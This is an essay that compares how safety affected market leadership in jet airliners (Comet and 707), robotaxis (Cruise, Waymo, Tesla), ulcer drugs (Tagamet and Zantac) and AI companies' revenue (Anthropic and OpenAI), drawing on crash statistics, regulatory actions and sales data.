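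The British findings came in time for the production 707, which first flew in 1957. Boeing gave it a thicker skin than the Comet's and internal straps to stop a tear from spreading. De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, later recalled American manufacturers telling him privately that the same thing would have happened to one of them if it had not happened to the Comet. If they were right, the Comet saved Boeing from a disaster. But Douglas and de Havilland could read the same findings, so the findings do not explain why airlines preferred the 707 to a Comet that no longer had the flaw.

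Size explains that better. The first Comet 4s seated at most 81 people, while a 707 could carry about twice as many and flew faster, so an airline could spread the cost of each crossing over many more fares. Range mattered a little later, because the earliest 707s, like the Comet 4, often had to refuel when flying west across the Atlantic. Boeing largely solved this problem with a larger version in 1959.

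Boeing also used the prototype to win a contract for the KC-135, a military tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. It built 803, which helped pay for factories and gave its engineers practice. Douglas competed for the tanker contract and lost. Its DC-8 was similar in size to the 707 but entered service 11 months later and sold about half as many, which suggests the tanker work helped Boeing beat Douglas. The tanker work was less important in beating the Comet, since even without it Douglas sold nearly five times as many jets as de Havilland.

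De Havilland lost four years to the grounding, at a time when no other Western company had a jet airliner in service. More sales in those years might have paid for a larger Comet. If de Havilland had kept selling the Comet but never built a larger one, the 707 would probably still have won, only later. Boeing entered later and learned from the Comet's accidents, but there is little sign that caution was the reason it entered later.

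### Cruise's short lead in San Francisco

Cruise is only partly a case of a leader losing to a later entrant. Its main rival, Waymo, began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed, and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But in San Francisco, Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, began charging for driverless rides before Waymo could. Cruise started in June 2022, and Waymo had to wait until August 2023, when the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for rides around the clock.

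Almost immediately, one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car could not avoid hitting her. It had tracked her correctly until then, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. It dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive.

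### What Cruise left out

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. Those giving the briefings planned to play a video of the crash and wait for questions. In three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and no one from Cruise told them what they had missed. These findings come from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, whose report Cruise published in January 2024. The lawyers said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

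The law firm had an interest in the outcome. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that its clients included both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that it wrote almost nothing about General Motors' role. Smith, a legal scholar, thinks Cruise's worst conduct was towards the public. Cruise's staff did not yet know of the dragging when the company first told journalists about the crash, but after they found out, Cruise deliberately left that account uncorrected.

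Cruise's written reports did it more harm than the meetings. The company had to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, a description of events before, during and after the crash. Its first report left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the accident, although Cruise had given the agency the full video. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for filing a false report with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise kept to the terms.

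Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fine did. On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the DMV objected to the manoeuvre, which may have injured the woman further, and to Cruise's failure to disclose it. Within days Cruise had grounded its driverless cars across the country (Hull and Welch, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff.

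Cruise put some cars back on the road with human drivers in 2024, but General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and increasing competition. A more patient owner might have kept Cruise going, so the accident does not fully explain its end. But the accident did give Waymo more than a year to expand while its closest rival carried no paying passengers.

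### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reported that the company was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas. In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September.

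Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The figures below cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

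Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, including crashes that were not its fault. The human figures come from police records for similar vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury figure, because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, describes this method.

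An outside study supports Waymo's claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers, but estimates a smaller difference. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was only 35% lower. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

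Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during that period, so the study cannot show how safe they are there. Its cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This matters more as the fleet grows. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

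The figures compare Waymo with human drivers, so they do not show that it was safer than Cruise. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, including those with a human supervising, but only Waymo had published its mileage. Waymo has also made serious mistakes. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The better evidence of Waymo's care is that it worked on the technology for 11 years before opening a driverless service to the public, and then published numbers that others could use to judge it.

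Waymo may also have lost some business by being cautious. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause. Rides reached a record in September, after the cars had begun to return to freeways.

### Tesla and Zoox

By July 2026, Tesla had driven 380,000 miles without a human supervisor in the car, with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). Even if "notable" means any crash with an injury, this is weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate in Waymo's table, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average 0.38 × 3.77 = 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have about a one-in-four chance of having none.

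Tesla passed one million such miles by early September (James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), still less than half a percent of Waymo's total. Tesla then launched the Cybercab, a car designed to drive itself, which had eight crashes in two months (Loynds (2026), *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The crashes were less serious than the count suggests. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles an hour, and the two that caused injuries happened in tests with a driver aboard (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). A persistent critic of Tesla argues that crashes across its robotaxi service are rising faster than its mileage (Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*), but the service is too new to tell whether this is right.

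Amazon's Zoox opened in Las Vegas in 2025 with a box-shaped vehicle with no steering wheel (eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). The IIHS researchers found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024, but could not calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage.

### Why these accidents ended a lead

A Comet crash was impossible to hide, and once investigators had found the cause, everyone knew which manufacturer was responsible. Cruise described only part of its crash, but the car's cameras had recorded the rest. An AI model's part in a fraud or a cyberattack would often be harder to prove, especially if the criminal had used several models.

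Officials could then act on behalf of people who had not chosen to use the service. The woman hurt in San Francisco was not Cruise's customer, and its riders had little reason to leave a service that had not hurt them, but the suspension forced them to stop using it. It would have done so even if Cruise had a strong network effect, although robotaxis have little of one and riders can switch companies by opening another app.

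Cruise's suspension helped Waymo because Waymo was already driving paying passengers around the same streets. No rival jet airliner was carrying passengers when Britain grounded the Comet, so airlines went back to propeller aircraft for four years. That gave de Havilland time to repair its design and compete closely with Boeing to start transatlantic jet service. A careful entrant that hopes to benefit from a leader's accident therefore can't spend too long perfecting its product. The accident must also be small enough for others to survive and learn from, which may not be true of accidents involving much more capable AI.

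### How one company's accident can hurt the others

Cruise's crash could easily have hurt Waymo too. On the day the DMV suspended Cruise, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, renewed his call for the state to reverse its "unlimited expansion" of all driverless cars (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The utilities commission put Waymo's request to expand on hold in February 2024 but approved it in March.

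An earlier death had also affected companies that were not involved. In March 2018 an Uber test car, with a backup driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its tests, and Toyota paused its own on American public roads. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, the same year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe.

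The Comet crashes did little lasting damage to confidence in jets. Pan American ordered 45 jets from Boeing and Douglas in October 1955, eight months after the British inquiry published the cause of the crashes. The airline could see that the fault lay in the Comet's structure and that other manufacturers could avoid it. Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety officials, wants people to judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. Waymo had published enough data for outsiders to do that, but its competitors had not, so after a crash by another company, the public could still be unable to tell how common such failures were.

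## How Zantac overtook Tagamet as the safer second drug

Zantac, an ulcer drug from the British company Glaxo, reached American pharmacies in 1983, six years after Tagamet. It cost over 50% more than Tagamet, yet by 1988 it was outselling it. Doctors chose Zantac partly because it interfered with fewer other medicines. No regulator forced patients off Tagamet, whereas California had forced riders off Cruise. Safety helped Zantac more clearly than it helped Facebook or Firefox, although marketing probably helped Zantac more than safety did. In 2020 the American government asked companies to withdraw Zantac because it could contain a probable carcinogen that tests had not found in Tagamet.

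### What the two drugs do

Between 10% and 15% of Americans get peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the intestine. Stomach acid makes them worse. Until the 1970s doctors prescribed hourly milk or antacids to neutralise the acid, and operated if that failed. Some drugs reduced acid by blocking a chemical messenger that the body also uses elsewhere, so they caused blurred vision and a racing heart.

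Tagamet (cimetidine), which the American company SmithKline launched in the United States in August 1977, was more selective. Cells in the stomach lining make acid when histamine, another messenger, attaches to a receptor on them. Tagamet occupies that receptor so that histamine can't attach. Drugs of this kind heal 70% to 80% of ulcers in the upper intestine within four to six weeks, and patients can take them at home. Tagamet was therefore the first capable incumbent, though other acid-reducing drugs came before it.

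Zantac (ranitidine) blocks the same receptor as Tagamet with a different molecule, which Tagamet's patent did not cover. The difference mattered because part of Tagamet's molecule also attaches to liver enzymes that break down other medicines, and Zantac affects those enzymes much less. A patient who took Tagamet with the blood thinner warfarin could build up too much warfarin and bleed. Berndt, Pindyck and Azoulay (1999), in *Network Effects and Diffusion in Pharmaceutical Markets*, note that Tagamet also interfered with drugs for anxiety and asthma, and that this mattered most for elderly people, who often take several medicines.

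By June 1983 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recorded ten harmful interactions for Tagamet. It recorded none for Zantac until January 1992. Doctors had also linked Tagamet to nausea, diarrhoea, drowsiness and, in men, low sperm counts and swollen breasts. Patients originally had to take Tagamet four times a day, but Zantac only twice.

### How Zantac took the lead

*The Roles of Marketing, Product Quality, and Price Competition* (Berndt, Bui and colleagues, 1996) gives the fullest account of the contest. Within a year of its launch, Zantac had about a quarter of the two drugs' combined sales, and it passed Tagamet in January 1988. Zantac took many of those sales from Tagamet. Tagamet's drugstore sales peaked in April 1984 at about 46 million days of treatment a month. By May 1993 they had fallen to 21 million, while Zantac's had reached 54 million.

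In 1982–84 dollars, Tagamet cost about 80 cents a day when Zantac arrived at $1.25. SmithKline responded by raising Tagamet's price, which narrowed Zantac's premium from 56% to 25% over ten years. Two more drugs of the same kind entered the market in that time. The table shows prices in the same dollars and each drug's share of the four drugs' drugstore sales.

| Drug | Company | US launch | Price per day, May 1993 | Share, May 1993 |
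|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagamet | SmithKline | August 1977 | $1.44 | 21% |
| Zantac | Glaxo | Mid-1983 | $1.80 | 55% |
| Pepcid | Merck | October 1986 | $1.41 | 15% |
| Axid | Eli Lilly | April 1988 | $1.62 | 9% |

Glaxo marketed Zantac with another drug company, Hoffmann-La Roche, so two sales forces visited doctors. In the launch month, they spent over 350,000 minutes talking to doctors about Zantac, about twice as long as SmithKline's salespeople had spent at Tagamet's launch. They stressed Zantac's simpler dosing and Tagamet's side effects.

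SmithKline brought out a twice-a-day Tagamet within 18 months, and later a once-a-day version. The company could do little about Tagamet's interactions with other drugs, which came from the molecule itself. Glaxo also won approval in May 1986 to sell Zantac for acid reflux, a very common condition whose mild form is heartburn. Tagamet would probably have worked for reflux too, but SmithKline could not promote it for reflux until the FDA approved that use in March 1991.

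### How much safety contributed

Berndt, Bui and colleagues had monthly figures from August 1977 to May 1993 for sales, prices, journal advertising and the minutes salespeople spent with doctors. They estimated how the ratio of each later drug's sales to Tagamet's changed with price, sales visits, drug interactions, approval for reflux, time on the market and order of entry.

Companies may send out more salespeople when a drug is already selling well, which would make sales visits look more effective than they are. The researchers tried to correct for this by using outside influences on marketing, such as new FDA approvals and how heavily each company promoted its other drugs.

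They measured the effect of interactions by adding one to each drug's count, so that a drug with none would not produce a zero, and dividing. By 1993 Zantac had one interaction and Tagamet twelve, which gives a ratio of 2/13. In the version of the model that covers only those two drugs, the effect on relative sales is

(2/13)^−0.099 = 1.20

so Zantac sold 20% more, relative to Tagamet, than it would have with the same number of interactions. In the version that covers all four drugs, the exponent is −0.232 and the gain is 54%. The other estimates convert in a similar way.

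| Difference between Zantac and Tagamet | Effect on relative sales, two drugs | Effect on relative sales, four drugs |
|---|---|---|
| One interaction against twelve | +20% | +54% |
| 25% higher price | −18% | −14% |
| Doubling Zantac's total minutes of sales visits | +86% | +59% |
| Approval for reflux when Tagamet has none | +10% | +5% |
| Another year on the market | +14% | +17% |
| Entering one place later | No clear effect | −40% |

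In May 1993 Zantac outsold Tagamet by about 2.6 to 1. These estimates imply that Zantac would still have led without its advantage in drug interactions, by 2.1 or 1.7 to 1, depending on the version of the estimates. If Glaxo had instead kept that advantage but made half as many sales visits, the ratio would have fallen further, to 1.4 or 1.6 to 1.

This calculation probably understates the effect of safety, because much of the sales pitch was about safety. The same visits might have persuaded fewer doctors if the salespeople had had nothing to say against Tagamet. In separate work on ulcer drugs, Azoulay found that marketing influenced sales more than clinical research did, but also that good research results led companies to do more marketing.

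Time on the market is an even bigger difficulty. Its effect compounds, multiplying Zantac's relative sales by roughly four over almost ten years. The model does not explain why. Doctors may have been getting used to Zantac, or its reputation for safety may have been spreading. Zantac's advantage in drug interactions also barely changed during the period, so the two-drug version of the model had little variation from which to estimate that advantage's effect.

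Dosing had no clear effect on sales, perhaps because SmithKline matched Zantac's schedule so soon. The 1999 study by Berndt and colleagues approached the question differently, by estimating how much each feature added to the price a drug could command. Each extra interaction took about 4 cents off the daily price, and each extra daily dose about 13 cents. At launch, then, ten fewer interactions were worth about 41 cents to Zantac and two fewer doses about 26 cents. Tagamet's popularity was worth about 16 cents to SmithKline. That leaves Zantac with a net advantage of 51 cents, most of the 62 cents by which the researchers thought its price exceeded Tagamet's. (The 1996 study's prices imply a smaller gap, of 45 cents.)

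By this measure, safety was Zantac's most valuable advantage. But Tagamet had about ten drug interactions while each of the other three drugs had one or none, so the estimate may also include the effect of anything else doctors disliked about Tagamet.

### Fact and salesmanship

Some of Zantac's reputation for safety went beyond the evidence. In a comment published with the 1996 study, the economist Valerie Suslow compared the rankings of eight ulcer drugs in a survey of doctors with those in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a standard guide to prescription drugs.

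| | Tagamet, doctors | Tagamet, guide | Zantac, doctors | Zantac, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 6th | 3rd | 2nd | 5th |
| Interactions | 8th | 7th | 4th | 3rd or 4th |
| Healing rate | 5th | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |

The doctors were right about interactions but ranked the two drugs in the wrong order on side effects. Suslow thought Glaxo's launch campaign had probably formed these opinions, which were then hard to change. Berndt and colleagues also warned that a newer drug can look safer simply because doctors have had less time to discover its problems.

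There is also little sign that Glaxo was more careful than SmithKline. Its scientists wanted to copy Tagamet's success and developed ranitidine quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zantac’s Maker Kept Quiet About Cancer Risks for 40 Years* (2023). Glaxo received its American patent in 1978, only a year after Tagamet went on sale in the United States, so its chemists could have learned little from American patients' experience with Tagamet. They had found a molecule that caused fewer interactions, which a company can do without spending more time or money on safety than its rival.

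### Why safety could sell

Doctors who prescribed Tagamet had a professional duty to patients who suffered its side effects, and might face a lawsuit if something went wrong. Zantac's higher price was easier to accept because doctors did not pay for the drug and insurance often covered part of the patient's bill.

Doctors could also find out about the differences that mattered to them. The FDA required companies to test drugs in trials before selling them. Published guides listed known interactions, so a doctor whose patient took warfarin could look up the risk before choosing a drug. People deciding between Google and DuckDuckGo had no comparable way to look up how a stored search history might harm them.

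Switching drugs was also easy, because a course of treatment often lasted only weeks and a doctor could prescribe a different drug next time. Sales of these drugs were growing by about 15% a year, so many patients were taking one for the first time.

Patients gained nothing directly from taking the same drug as other people, but the 1999 study suggests that widespread use reassured doctors that a drug worked and that prescribing it was accepted practice, which might protect them in court. The effect was modest, since a quarter fewer users just before Zantac arrived would have lowered Tagamet's daily price of 75 cents by only about 4 cents. Zantac also had 30% of the European market before its American launch.

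Pepcid and Axid had the same opportunities as Zantac but did much less well. Both seemed to cause even fewer interactions and side effects, patients needed only one dose a day, and by 1993 Pepcid was the cheapest of the four. But Zantac had already removed most of the interactions and side effects, so doctors who had switched to it had little reason to switch again. Both newcomers had also had only a little over a third of Zantac's total minutes with doctors. The 40% penalty for each later place in the order of entry, close to what studies of other markets have found, would have held them back further.

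### The risk that doctors could not see

Zantac became the world's best-selling prescription drug, and for years it brought in nearly half of Glaxo's sales, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Glaxo Knew About Zantac* (2023). By 1996 the top seller was Prilosec, a more powerful drug that shut down the stomach's acid pumps.

In 2019 an independent laboratory found NDMA, a probable human carcinogen that also occurs at low levels in food and water, in ranitidine. The FDA then found that the amount rose as the tablets aged, and rose faster if they got warm. Many samples were within the safe limit, but the agency could not know how long or where people had kept their tablets. In April 2020 it asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine. Its tests had found no NDMA in Tagamet, Pepcid or Prilosec.

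An interaction with warfarin can show up within days, and a doctor who knows about it can look for it. A cancer caused by a contaminant would appear years later and look like any other cancer. Customers comparing AI models have a similar problem, since they can see a wrong answer at once but may never notice a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

Glaxo may have known more about Zantac's risks than doctors did. Fierce Pharma's *GSK was warned repeatedly about Zantac impurity but played down risks* summarises Bloomberg's finding that the company's own scientists and outside researchers had raised the possibility of a carcinogen over several decades. The FDA had considered the risk before it approved Zantac in 1983. Glaxo, now GSK, says there is "no consistent or reliable evidence" that the drug causes cancer.

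The courts have not settled whether Zantac harmed anyone. In 2024 GSK offered more than $2 billion to settle claims, which resolved most of the cases against it (Claims Journal (2025)). In July 2025 Delaware's highest court rejected the expert testimony that linked Zantac to cancer (Bloomberg Law, *Delaware Court Sides With Zantac Makers on Cancer Claims* (2025)). Tagamet's drug interactions were a proven danger, while Zantac's cancer risk may have been small or nonexistent, so it would be wrong to conclude that Tagamet was the safer drug all along. But for 36 years doctors could not consider NDMA when comparing the two drugs, because they did not know about it.

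Ranitidine is back on sale in the United States. The FDA (2025) approved a more stable version in November 2025, with instructions to keep the tablets in their original bottle and throw them away 90 days after opening it. One manufacturer supplies it, by prescription only, according to The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026). Zantac 360, which Americans can buy without a prescription, now contains famotidine, the active ingredient in Pepcid.

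## How Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue

Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI by the second quarter of 2026, even though ChatGPT had more than 100 million users before Anthropic had sold much. Anthropic grew mainly by selling to businesses, especially to their software teams. There is little independent evidence that these customers chose it for safety, whereas Glaxo's salespeople could tell doctors which drug interactions Zantac avoided. OpenAI still has far more users, and since the summer of 2026 it has been winning back business spending with better models and lower prices.

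### What holding back cost Google and Anthropic

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google and Anthropic already had working chatbots, but neither had opened one to the general public.

Google had announced LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, in May 2021. One of its engineers found LaMDA so convincing that in June 2022 he publicly claimed it was conscious. Google let people try a few restricted demonstrations but held back a general release because executives worried that the model would say false or offensive things, harming the public and Google's reputation. Google also had less reason to hurry than a start-up, since a chatbot might take business from its search engine.

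Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also wanted to avoid setting off a race between AI companies. OpenAI set one off within months, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race very little. Anthropic began offering Claude to businesses in March 2023 and opened a public website that July.

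ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. Google hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Two researchers who had helped build LaMDA had left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release it. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license their start-up's technology and hire them back.

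But Google could still put its chatbot, now called Gemini, in front of billions of people through its search engine and Android phones. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% would use Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

Anthropic had no such audience, so it may have lost more from the delay. Consumers bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), which works out to about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic could not have counted on winning that business by releasing Claude first. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, and Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to serve so many people. Missing the consumer market may also have helped Anthropic by letting it concentrate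 on businesses, which turned out to pay very well.

The launch of ChatGPT also helped OpenAI's rivals find customers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that business adoption of AI jumped after the launch. Anthropic could then sell to companies that OpenAI had already persuaded to try the technology.

### The revenue record

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales. It rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The two companies' quarterly revenues, in billions of dollars, show when Anthropic passed OpenAI.

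| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1.4 | about 3.8 |
| January to March 2026 | 4.7 | about 5.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |

Anthropic's figures come from the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported the latest figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from people who saw what it told investors. PYMNTS (2026) relayed the second-quarter figure in *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time*, and Dina (2026) relayed the third-quarter figure in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The two approximate figures were calculated from reported growth rates.

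In December 2025, Dario Amodei called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026), and it did so in about six months. Anthropic has now led for two quarters, and its lead grew from $4.9 billion in the first to $7.0 billion in the second. Both companies grew by nearly half in the second quarter, so Anthropic's revenue stayed at about 1.7 times OpenAI's.

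OpenAI's revenue never fell. Anthropic passed OpenAI mostly through new business, as Facebook did when it caught up with MySpace in the United States.

### Whether the two companies count alike

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models through their cloud services, and Anthropic and OpenAI record some of these sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). When Microsoft sells $100 of OpenAI's models through its cloud, OpenAI counts only its own share, about $20.

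American accounting rules allow both methods. Anthropic considers itself the seller and the cloud company its distributor, while OpenAI considers Microsoft the seller. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic's method inflated its figures (Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*).

She was right that the method makes Anthropic's revenue look larger, but it does not explain the company's lead. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that counting only its own share of cloud sales would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%. Semafor reported that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion a year, or $2 billion a quarter, if it counted the full value of its cloud sales. Applying these estimates to the third quarter gives the following figures, in billions of dollars.

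| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Both count only their own share of cloud sales | 15.3 to 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Both count the full value of cloud sales | 17.0 | up to 12.0 |

Both estimates come from unnamed people and predate the third-quarter results. But even if OpenAI's uncounted cloud sales had doubled by then, its total would have been about $14 billion. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's own figure also includes the 20% of revenue it pays to Microsoft.

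Run rates overstate revenue in a different way. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, but four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion. It gets the annualised figure by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, and the last four weeks of a fast-growing quarter bring in the most. Quarterly revenue avoids this problem because the companies have already earned it.

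### How a product with fewer users earned more

OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users. Anthropic has far fewer, but some of its customers spend enormous amounts.

Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, publishes an index of what those businesses spend on AI. Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that in October 2026 the median company among the top 1% of spenders paid $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median company overall. One employee at the median top-spending company therefore brings in as much revenue as about 500 people with $20 monthly subscriptions. The top 1% of businesses accounted for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned in Ramp's data.

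Most of that spending pays for programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. With Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in February 2025, a programmer describes a task, and Claude then edits the files, runs the program and fixes its own mistakes. It may work for hours and process far more text than it would in a chat. Businesses often pay by the amount of text, so one programmer can run up a very large bill.

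In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst called Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth. By February 2026, Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion, which was only about 18% of Anthropic's total run rate of $14 billion, but Anthropic also sells Claude to companies that make rival coding tools. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, or about $550 million (程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*). Some investors have guessed, though nobody has confirmed, that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, popular coding tools that let programmers choose between Claude and other models.

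Google and Amazon, which both own stakes in Anthropic, also helped by selling Claude to their cloud customers. This gave a young company without a famous consumer product a way to reach large businesses. For example, a bank that already rented computers from Amazon could add Claude to the same bill.

### How easily customers moved back

OpenAI launched new models in July 2026, and its revenue growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to nearly 50% in the third, while Anthropic's fell from 144% to 47%. Some slowdown was inevitable after Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in three months, but programmers had also become less impressed with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that people disliked several versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Kharazian said in August that developers were increasingly choosing another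 OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*).

OpenAI had also cut its prices sharply. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models became some of the cheapest on the market and that more software engineers began using them. Anthropic responded with lower prices and discounts, which reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. They would probably have bought less, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

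OpenAI's recovery is easier to see in spending than in the number of businesses that pay each company. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that 41% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI in May 2026. By October the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%, so Anthropic's lead had widened from about two percentage points to about four. But a business counts as a customer if it makes any payment during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so one that pays Anthropic $20 and OpenAI $1 million counts equally for both.

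Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI, and the shares paying each of the two companies add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, or about half of the businesses that bought AI. Such a business can move most of its work from Claude to ChatGPT without changing Ramp's customer count, as long as it keeps paying both.

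The shift is clearer in spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily change models. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that in the week of September 7, customers there spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. That same month on Ramp, spending on Astra passed spending on Fable, Anthropic's most expensive widely available model. In October, spending on OpenAI's models grew by 2.1% and spending on Anthropic's grew by 0.5%.

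Neither source covers the whole market. Many of Ramp's customers are technology companies, and its data leaves out large businesses that use other payment systems, while OpenRouter mostly serves developers. Marshall's own survey covered 169 organisations with at least 100 staff, many of them mid-sized and outside technology. It asked which platform they mainly used to coordinate AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. OpenAI came first with 33%, followed by Google with 24%, and Anthropic had 11%. The respondents volunteered, and Anthropic had led the June survey, so the ranking may reflect who answered more than it reflects the market. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's lead may depend heavily on programmers.

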